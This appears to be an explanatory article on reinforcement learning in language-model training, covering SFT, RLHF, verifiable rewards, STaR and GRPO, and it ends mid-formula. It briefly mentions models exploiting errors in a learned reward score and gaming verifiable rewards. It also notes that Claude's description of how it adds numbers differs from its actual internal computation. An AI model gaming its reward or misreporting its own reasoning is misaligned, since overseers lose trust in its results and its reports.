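# Reinforcement learning as the third stage of language-model training

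## What are the three stages, and what does each learn from?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually train one in three stages. Pre-training adjusts the network until it predicts ordinary text well, most of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on example answers, so that the network responds to a question instead of continuing it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

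### Predicting the next token

Before any training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed list, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In his general-audience lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) says GPT-4's list has 100,277 tokens. The phrase "hello world" becomes two tokens.

In each training step, the network receives a window of text, perhaps a few thousand tokens long, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The text already contains the true next token, so nobody has to label anything. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the true token's probability slightly and lower the others.

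The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6, so a confident mistake is expensive. Over a document $z$ the costs add up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $z_t$ for the token at position $t$, $z_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the network computes.

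People wrote this text mostly for other people to read. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages that Karpathy treats as fairly typical, is 44 terabytes, or about 15 trillion tokens. Nathan Lambert (2026) says in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that developers often train on 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens.

The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed this with George W. Bush, then went on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page listing officeholders might. Tülu 3, a version of the same model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

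### Imitating chosen answers

SFT replaces the documents with pairs: a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that somebody judged worth copying. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the same loss as in pre-training, apart from the names of the texts. Karpathy calls the stage "algorithmically identical to pre-training", with only the dataset changed. PyTorch's guide to post-training explains one small difference in practice. The network takes in the prompt as context, but the loss counts only the response tokens, because the aim is to learn to answer the question, not to write it.

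In 2022 OpenAI paid contractors to write the answers by hand. By 2025, according to Karpathy, developers were using language models to draft much of this material, and people still curated it. Either way, training gives the network a correct next token at every position of a text it did not generate.

### Practicing against a score

An RL run needs prompts but no example answers. Its vocabulary comes from an older field in which programs learned to play games or steer robots. In that field, a policy is a rule that gives probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The model is the policy, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token.

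A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt, including the final answer and any reasoning text before it (the chain of thought). A verifier checks whether the rollout succeeded, for example by comparing its last number with a known answer or by running a generated program against a test suite. The result determines the reward $r(x,y)$, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

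*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the objectives of SFT and RL and their gradients. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ in the table is the same sum over tokens as before. $N$ is the number of prompts, and the inner sum in the RL column runs over every answer the model could give, each weighted by its probability.

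| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | lower $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ | raise $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\, r(x_i, y)$ |
| Source of $y$ | the dataset | the model's own sampling |
| Push on the parameters | $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | $r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ |

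The last row is the most informative. Both columns contain the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the text $y$ more likely. SFT moves in that direction for every answer in the dataset. RL moves in it for text that the model has just generated, and by an amount that depends on the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed rollout contributes nothing and a successful one counts much as an SFT example would, except that no one outside the model wrote it. (Working algorithms such as GRPO also compare rollouts with one another, so that failures push the other way.)

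Jiang and colleagues also do the reverse and rewrite SFT as a form of RL. The model samples an answer and gets zero reward unless it matches the dataset's answer token for token. A match gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so a less probable match gets a larger reward. Averaged over the model's samples, the resulting update equals the SFT update. Seen this way, SFT rewards only the dataset's answer, while RL with a verifier rewards any answer that passes the check, including solutions that no person would have thought to write down.

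Reinforcement learning gives the network less detailed feedback than training on worked solutions does. A worked solution 300 tokens long provides 300 separate targets. A rollout of the same length gets a single reward, and the basic update applies that number to every token, in good steps and bad alike. In older RL problems, a reward could arrive at every step, as Lambert notes in comparing the two settings.

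Zhao and colleagues sort all training after the first stage by where the text comes from. Training is on-policy when the current model generated the text, and off-policy when the text came from any other source, such as a contractor, a different model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT is usually off-policy, and RL as described here is on-policy. The source of the text determines which situations the training covers. Off-policy text can include steps the model would almost never take unaided, while on-policy text reflects the model's own habits, including the mistakes it makes when working alone.

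Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another, can be either SFT or on-policy training. If a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one imitates them, that is SFT on machine-written examples. If the weaker model writes the solutions and the stronger one supplies token probabilities for them, the training is on-policy, even though the guidance comes from another model.

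### Exposition, worked examples, practice problems

Karpathy's lecture compares the three stages to the parts of a school textbook. Pre-training corresponds to the exposition, which makes up most of a chapter and which a student reads for background. SFT corresponds to the occasional worked examples, whose full solutions the student imitates. RL corresponds to the practice problems, for which the student has the question and the final answer at the back of the book, but not the steps between them, and has to try different approaches until one works. In a post that the blog Limboy reprints, Karpathy adds that developers had given models plenty of exposition and worked solutions, while practice was still "a nascent, emerging frontier".

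The comparison is accurate about the data. An answer key is a verifier because it specifies the final answer but not how to reach it. The comparison is less accurate about the learning, because a student who gets a problem wrong can find the faulty line and work out what went wrong, while the basic RL update uses only the score. It also assumes that there is an answer key, and until about the end of 2024 most RL on language models was done without one.

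### From human preferences to automatic checks

RL became a standard part of language-model training through a method for handling requests that have no answer key, such as writing a story or summarizing an article. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, a close forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

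The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 training prompts. For a further set of 33,000 prompts the contractors wrote nothing. They ranked between four and nine answers that models had generated, and the team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training sets these numbers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

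$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half.

The last step was RL proper. On 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the fine-tuned model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters to raise

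$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. On average it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a model that optimizes hard against a learned score can exploit the score's errors. For most of their models, they also mixed in some ordinary pre-training updates, which greatly reduced the performance drops that RL otherwise caused on several standard language tests.

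The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked well by its own measure, the preferences of contractors. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But people often differ in these judgments. Two contractors comparing the same answers agreed only about 73% of the time, and the reward models, which supply the score for RL, predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

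A reward model is unnecessary when an answer key exists. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this approach RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF training setup, including the penalty for drift, but replaced the learned score with a check that gives a reward only when the answer is verifiably correct. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test.

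The first results were modest. Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR to a model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT and preference training. Its score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed. Another finding was a better indication of what came later. Training worked better with the verified reward alone than with the reward model's score added to it.

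OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 showed what much longer training of this kind could do. In December 2025, Karpathy (2025) described RLVR in *2025 LLM Year in Review* as the de facto new major stage and credited it with most of that year's gains in capability. That review lists RLHF and RLVR separately, which makes four stages, while the textbook comparison has three, as does any count that groups both under RL. His explanation is that SFT and RLHF are short stages, while an objective reward that a model cannot game allows much longer training.

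The claim that a model "cannot game" a verifiable reward is too strong, because the reward covers only what the check tests. Lambert and colleagues had already found that as RLVR moved a model further from its starting point, its average score across their whole test suite usually fell. Still, the known answer to an arithmetic problem stays reliable as training continues, while a learned model of someone's preferences becomes less reliable, and RLVR does train for longer.

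Developers have also added a stage before RL, called mid-training. It continues next-token prediction on a smaller body of text, which Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes as the highest-quality web text plus reasoning traces, or written-out chains of thought. The traces begin to teach the model to reason before it answers, which Lambert considers crucial to good results from large RL runs. Mid-training overlaps so heavily with SFT, which now also uses full reasoning traces, that Lambert's diagram of the three stages puts the two in a single box. Mid-training also makes it less clear what counts as a "base model". Lambert is unsure whether any base model, public or inside the companies, still has almost no ability to produce a chain of thought. An experiment that applies RL "directly to the base model" may therefore start with a model already trained on many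 reasoning traces.

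## Why might human-written solutions not suit a model?

Karpathy doubts that a clear, correct solution by someone who understands the subject is the right text for a model to imitate in SFT on a math problem, and this doubt is the main reason he gives for a third stage. A written solution has to reach the right answer and also be pleasant for a person to follow. A solution that is pleasant to follow may be a poor way for a network that produces one token at a time to reach the answer.

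### A fixed amount of computation per token

To produce a token, a model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, about 100 in a large model by Karpathy's early-2025 estimate. A pass takes somewhat more computation when the text is longer, but the number of layers does not depend on how hard the next token is. The word "the" gets as many layers as the result of a long division. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model cannot finish it within one token. It has to write down an intermediate result, because only written tokens carry a finished result from the top of the stack back to the bottom for the next pass. A solution of $T$ tokens from a model with $L$ layers therefore allows at most about $T \times L$ layers of consecutive computation.

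In Karpathy's example, Emily buys 3 apples and 2 oranges for $13. Each orange costs $2, and the model has to find the price of an apple. A contractor writing a solution for SFT could open with "The answer is $3" and then explain why, or could work out the cost of the oranges, subtract it from the total and divide. Both solutions are correct, but the first requires the model to do the whole calculation before it writes "3", while the second lets it write out one step at a time.

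| Solution | Text just before the number | Number | Calculation left for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The answer is $ | 3 | (13 − 2 × 2) ÷ 3 |
| Builds up | The oranges cost 2 × $2 = $ | 4 | 2 × 2 |
| | The apples cost $13 − $4 = $ | 9 | 13 − 4 |
| | One apple costs $9 ÷ 3 = $ | 3 | 9 ÷ 3 |

In the answer-first solution, the model must solve the whole problem to produce a single token, and the text after that token only justifies the answer. SFT raises the probability of the 3 even if the model cannot do the calculation in one pass. In that case, the model can lower its loss on that token only by learning what the answers to such problems tend to look like, so it is being trained to guess.

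Karpathy tried this on ChatGPT. Told to answer immediately, it still gave $3, because the numbers are small enough for one pass. He then changed the problem to 23 apples and 177 oranges, with the oranges at $4 each and a total of $869. The immediate answer was $5. When he let the model work through the steps, it reached the correct answer, $7. This is one demonstration on one model, and a newer model may well handle larger numbers in one pass. But the limit follows from the architecture, so a better model raises it without removing it.

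The same limit makes it hard to choose between several good solutions. Karpathy sets four side by side: a system of equations, an explanation in English, a line-by-line calculation, and the bare expression (13 − 4)/3 = 3. The expression is the cheapest, but it may ask too much of its last token. The English version may spend many tokens on steps the model could have taken in one. People cannot settle this by asking themselves which version is easiest, since their own sense of difficulty is no guide to what fits in a pass. Karpathy concludes that human labelers are "not in a good position to create these token sequences", and that the model should discover them by trial and error. He does grant that human solutions are useful for getting it started. (DeepSeek has advanced a related hypothesis, that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores.)

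### Knowledge the writer has and the model lacks

Human writers' knowledge may also differ from the model's. A large model's parameters contain more physics and chemistry than most of the people who write its examples know, and their solutions may leave much of it unused. A writer may also take for granted a fact that the parameters do not contain, and SFT still trains the model to state it. After many such examples, the model may learn to state facts confidently whether or not its parameters contain them.

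Karpathy illustrates this with a made-up name, Orson Kovats. In SFT data, a question about who somebody is usually comes with a confident answer, because the writer knew the answer or looked it up. Falcon 7B, an older open model, followed this pattern and described Kovats as an American author, then as a television character, then as a baseball player. To address this problem in Llama 3, Meta first tested what the model knew. It generated factual questions from documents, asked the model each one several times, and looked for questions the model kept getting wrong. For those, it added a training example in which the correct response is that the model does not know. The same example would be wrong for a model that knew the answer, so the right training answer depends on the model as well as the question.

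### Are the steps too large?

Karpathy makes three claims, which call for different remedies. If the steps are too large, a person can write smaller ones. If the model would rarely have phrased the text that way, a person can rephrase it. If the method itself is wrong for the model, neither remedy helps, and the model needs another method, which a person may be unable to supply. A wrong method would therefore be a much stronger reason for practice than awkward writing is.

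The cleanest evidence on step size comes from experiments with addition. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained networks with about 10.6 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, from random parameters and only on sums of numbers with up to three digits. Some networks were trained on sums in the ordinary form, 128+367=495, and others on sums with the digits of the result reversed, 128+367=594, so that the units came first.

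The order of the digits matters because of carrying. The sum 556+443 is 999, while 557+443 is 1000, so changing one units digit changes every digit of the result. A network that writes the leading digit first must consider all the digits at once. If it writes the units first, each new digit depends on only two digits of the problem and a carry of 0 or 1. Accuracy leveled off at slightly over 85% with the ordinary format, even with 10,000 training examples, but jumped to essentially 100% at around 2,500 examples with the reversed format. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also reports that networks learn three-digit addition from fewer examples when the result is reversed.

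Lee and colleagues then tried a scratchpad, a written record of the digit sums and carries before the answer. With a detailed scratchpad, the network learned to add perfectly from only 1,000 examples. But each example took 281 tokens, against 13 for an ordinary sum, so the reversed format needed the least text overall. When the team replaced the digit sums and carries in a shorter scratchpad with random ones and kept the final answers correct, the network learned more slowly but still reached full accuracy given enough examples. Evidently, it could learn to add without using the content of the written steps.

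Later work shows that the reversed format is not always better. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same design on sums of four numbers instead of two, and it learned faster with the ordinary format. In both formats, the networks learned the highest digits first rather than following the schoolbook order. The simplest explanation for the reversed format's advantage with two numbers is that it made each step smaller. With four, some other factor outweighed that benefit, so a person cannot predict the best format just by counting the operations in each step.

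Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci on 1,000 examples in each format. The model's earlier training data had already included a great deal of ordinary arithmetic.

| Format of the training examples | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.0% | 84.8% |
| Reversed digits | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Short scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Reversing the digits made the model much better at addition but worse at subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained model had to unlearn the ordinary way of writing sums, which a network trained from scratch does not have to do. Making the steps smaller can therefore make the text less familiar to the model. The detailed scratchpad was as unfamiliar as any other format in the table but gave the best results on both tasks, so steps that are small and explicit enough can make up for unfamiliar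 text.

### Is the text unfamiliar?

The usual measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Text that the model might have written itself has low perplexity.

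Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared training on human and machine answers to the same questions. They trained two small models from 2023, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The human answers came with the datasets, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 wrote the machine answers. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, Mistral scored 41.3% before any fine-tuning, 43.4% after training on 1,000 human solutions, and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. On competition algebra, the figures were 18.5%, 20.6% and 30.2%. Across five datasets, two trained models and two machine writers, training on machine answers gave the better score on the trained task in 19 of 20 comparisons, though the differences were tiny for Llama on programming tasks. Both trained models also had much lower perplexity on the machine answers than on the human ones.

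GPT-4 writes longer solutions than the people who wrote these datasets, so its solutions might be better training data simply because they take smaller steps. Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write even longer solutions. Its algebra solutions grew from about 329 tokens to 452, but Mistral's score after training on them fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. That drop is hard to explain if the main problem with human-written solutions is that their steps are too large.

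They also prompted GPT-4 and Claude to paraphrase their own answers without changing the meaning, then sorted the versions by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model being trained. Training on the lower-perplexity version gave better results in all twelve comparisons. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on answers with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% when the perplexity was 4.66. This is good evidence that wording itself matters, although answers with unusual wording may also be clumsier explanations.

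Another test separates wording from method. Mistral was given the human solutions and rewrote them in its own style, and the team kept the rewrites that still reached the right answer. Only 73.7% of the GSM8K rewrites passed, but training on them gave 51.0% accuracy, against 43.4% for the full set of originals. On algebra only 24% passed, and training on those gave 19.6%, against 17.4% for a matching set of about 240 human originals. If the methods people used had been the problem, a change of style should not have helped.

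*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result at larger scale with Google's PaLM 2 models. The researchers used about 5,000 competition problems that the model had solved at least once. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another on a randomly chosen correct solution that the model had written. The second copy did better on new problems. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write. But the comparison leaves out roughly a third of the 7,500 training problems because the model never solved them, and human solutions may have been most useful for those problems.

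Choosing training answers by low perplexity is not reliable, though. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that repetitive, step-by-step prose can get a low perplexity even when the model would seldom write that way. They therefore measured a candidate answer's perplexity after showing the model an example of its own work, and used this to choose among several ways of generating training answers. Over a wide range of tasks, the chosen method averaged 64.19%, against 62.97% for the average method. The benefit was concentrated in certain cases. For Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model, changing the method moved the score on a tool-use task from 33.9% to 45.7%, while on grade-school math and algebra the best and worst methods differed by less than two points.

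A further difficulty is that familiar text may have nothing to teach. Ordinary SFT pulls hard on a token the model finds improbable, but the low probability has two possible causes. The writer may have chosen an odd word where several would do, or the model may lack exactly the knowledge that the example is there to supply. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, address this by changing what the model has to match at each position. Ordinary SFT puts the whole target on the demonstrated token. Their version is

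$$Q_t = p_t\,\delta_{y_t} + (1 - p_t)\,\tilde{\pi}_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model already gives to the demonstrated token $y_t$, $\delta_{y_t}$ puts all the weight on that token, and $\tilde{\pi}_t$ blends the model's own predictions with those of a teacher model. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9, training is close to ordinary SFT. At 0.05, nearly all of the target comes from the blend. Without the teacher, the method would simply learn less from every surprising token, including the important ones. It did better than the alternatives across ten combinations of dataset and model.

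### Is the method wrong for the machine?

Models use methods that no school teaches. In 2025 Anthropic published a study that traced the internal computations of its model Claude. According to a summary by DeepLearning.AI, *Language model mysteries revealed*, Claude adds two numbers along parallel paths, with one estimating the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, though, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is how people write about addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers, similar to months arranged around a calendar wheel.

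Small networks also learn arithmetic in a different order from pupils. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao and colleagues found that a network learning to multiply a long number by a single digit learned the digits of the product from both ends at once. For addition, they replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random one, and the network then failed to learn the lower digits at all. A pupil who works from right to left would have had no trouble with the units. Their explanation is that the network first learns the strongest statistical link between problem and answer, which here involves the leading digits, and that this makes the weaker links learnable.

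These findings describe computation inside a single forward pass, which training examples don't prescribe. A worked solution determines which intermediate results get written down between passes. Claude can add numbers using parallel paths within one pass and still follow a person's plan for a ten-line problem, so the findings do not show that human-written methods are bad for a model.

Lee and colleagues tested one written method directly. When a small network subtracts 367 from 128, it can follow the familiar rule, which is to see that 367 is larger, compute 367 − 128 = 239 and put a minus sign in front. Or it can subtract digit by digit without comparing the numbers, arrive at −3 in the hundreds place and 61 in the rest, and finish with −300 + 61 = −239. Few people would choose the second method, but the network learned it considerably better, so the natural human method was the worse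 one to copy in this case. Most of the network's errors with the familiar rule came from misjudging which number was larger, which fits the claim about step size, because that rule requires comparing two whole numbers in one step.

The detailed scratchpad for addition, however, suggests that human methods can suit a model. It writes out the schoolbook algorithm in more detail than a pupil would, and it was the most successful format that Lee and colleagues tried. The experiments best support the claim about unfamiliar text, at least for the small models of 2023 and 2024. They also support the claim about large steps in arithmetic, with exceptions. The evidence that human methods are wrong for models is thin and comes mostly from networks far too small to hold a conversation.

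### When a stronger solver's text helps

Models often learn more from a stronger model's solutions than from their own, which counts against the idea that a model learns best from its own way of putting things. Mistral reached 59.7% on GSM8K when trained on GPT-4's answers, but only 44.9% when trained on its own correct answers, chosen from up to five attempts per question. In the PaLM 2 experiments, a small model learned more from several solutions per problem by a larger model than from its own solutions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since the larger model had solved more of the problems and could supply examples for them.

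Human-written explanations sometimes train a model better than its own answers do. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with written rationales, Mistral reached 68.0% after training on the human rationales and 58.6% after training on its own filtered answers. Ren and colleagues read the filtered answers and found many that had reached the right choice by unsound reasoning. Multiple-choice questions are easy to get right by luck, and the model then learns from the bad reasoning behind those lucky answers. The value of training on familiar text therefore depends on how well the filter removes such answers.

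Whether a stronger solver's solutions help a model depends heavily on the model being trained. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. Some copies learned from short solutions, and others from long reasoning traces, full of second thoughts and checks, written by a model trained to reason at length. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 34.2% on five math benchmarks after training on the short solutions and 27.0% after training on the long traces. Qwen2.5 32B averaged 59.3% with the short solutions and 73.0% with the long traces. In both model families tested, the long traces led to lower scores than the short solutions for every model with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and higher scores for every model with 7 billion or more.

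The teacher's size had a similar but weaker effect. The smallest learner, with half a billion parameters, scored 20.4% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Learners with at least 7 billion parameters did better with the larger teacher, usually by several points.

Machines wrote all of these solutions, so the failures of the small models have nothing to do with human writing. Nor does step size explain them easily, since a long trace spreads the work over more tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that missing knowledge is a large part of it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had specialized in mathematics showed a much smaller penalty for long traces than a general model of the same size. This fits Karpathy's worry that a solution may rest on things the learner does not have. It does not fit his conclusion that the learner should therefore find its own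 way, because the larger models did very well by copying. (Mixing a few long traces into mostly short solutions also helped the small ones.)

### What "cognition" can mean here

Karpathy's remark that a model's "cognition is different" is useful as a claim about what is easy or hard for the model. Only some calculations fit within one pass, only some phrasings are probable, and only some facts are available in the parameters. A person's limits differ in all three respects, and researchers can measure the model's without settling whether it thinks. The remark does not mean that each model has a private style of reasoning that only it can discover, because GPT-4's answers suited Mistral better than Mistral's own did. Nor does it mean that a chain of thought is a transcript of the model's computation, as Claude's account of its own addition shows.

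Much of the contrast between people and machines is also out of date. The human solutions in these experiments were mostly short answers written for benchmarks, and language models now draft much of the text that other models imitate. But a text still has to suit the particular model learning from it. The long traces that raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by almost 14 points lowered that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by seven, and the best text for either model will change as it trains.

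## How do sampled attempts and a checker train a model?

As a model trains, the text that suits it changes, and so does the text it generates. RL uses this by sampling, checking and updating in a loop, so that each new batch of rollouts comes from the latest model. DeepSeek made 10,400 such updates to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over the whole run.

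### Imitating the attempts that worked

The simplest version of the loop uses only SFT for training. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. They put a few examples of written-out reasoning in the prompt and had the model generate reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They discarded every attempt with a wrong final answer, without checking the reasoning. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the remaining attempts, used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round of attempts, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

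GPT-J reached 60.0% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, when the team trained it to give answers without reasoning. It reached 68.8% with the loop, although the attempts it learned from covered only about 70% of the training questions.

The loop stalls when the model keeps failing the remaining questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training set. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, had the model generate reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training on the result. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K the hints made little difference (10.7% with them, 10.1% without).

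STaR made one attempt per question, choosing the most probable token at each step. Rejection sampling draws several attempts at random and keeps the ones that pass. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more randomly, but this produced worse models. More of the right answers came from bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps gradually turned into nonsense. Random sampling is now standard, and DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, so the problem was probably the weak reasoning of GPT-J, the model Zelikman and colleagues trained, and not the sampling.

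### Why filtered imitation is a form of RL

STaR looks like SFT with a filter, but a short calculation connects it to RL. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct rollouts for a prompt $x$. The model's chance of success is their total probability:

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is also the average reward, which RL tries to raise. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of the separate probabilities. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, so

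$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in C(x)\big]$$

The expectation on the right averages the ordinary SFT update over correct rollouts only. So for a single prompt, RL and SFT on the model's own correct rollouts push the parameters in the same direction. The two updates differ only in length, by a factor of $p_\theta(x)$.

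That factor matters when there are many prompts. Suppose the model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. RL multiplies the average successful update by 0.5 for the easier problem and by 0.01 for the harder one. A trainer who averages the successful rollouts separately for each problem gives both the same weight. Dividing the equation by $p_\theta(x)$ shows that each of these averages is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$, since $\nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses this argument to show that rejection sampling raises the logarithm of the success probability, or something close to it when the number of samples is fixed.

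If the trainer pools all the attempts that pass the checker in one dataset, a problem solved eight times supplies eight examples and a problem solved once supplies one, so the problems are weighted as in ordinary RL again. The match with RL also holds only for samples from the current model. STaR takes many training steps on the same attempts, and as the model changes, they become examples from an older version of it.

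### Scoring attempts against one another

So far, failed rollouts have contributed nothing to the update. Most RL algorithms use them by subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward, so that the update becomes $(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The difference $r - b$ is called the advantage. The update makes a rollout more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it.

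Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the average update. The probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

and $b$ times zero is still zero. The baseline reduces noise instead. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, then without a baseline nearly every rollout gets a full push upward, and the updates depend heavily on which rollouts the program happened to draw. With a baseline of 0.9, a success gets a push of only 0.1 and a rare failure gets −0.9.

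PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates the baseline with a second network called a critic, which takes memory and computing time to train. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops the critic and compares rollouts for the same prompt. *G3PO* (2026) describes GRPO as widely seen as PPO's successor as the most commonly used method. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

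$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of 16 with 4 correct rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Other groups of 16 work out as follows.

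| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success therefore gets a push more than twice as strong as each of four successes does. In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so there is nothing to learn from the comparison. (The formula gives 0/0 there, and implementations avoid this by adding a tiny number to the denominator.)

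The full GRPO objective, in the form DeepSeek used, adds two safeguards. The program raises the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

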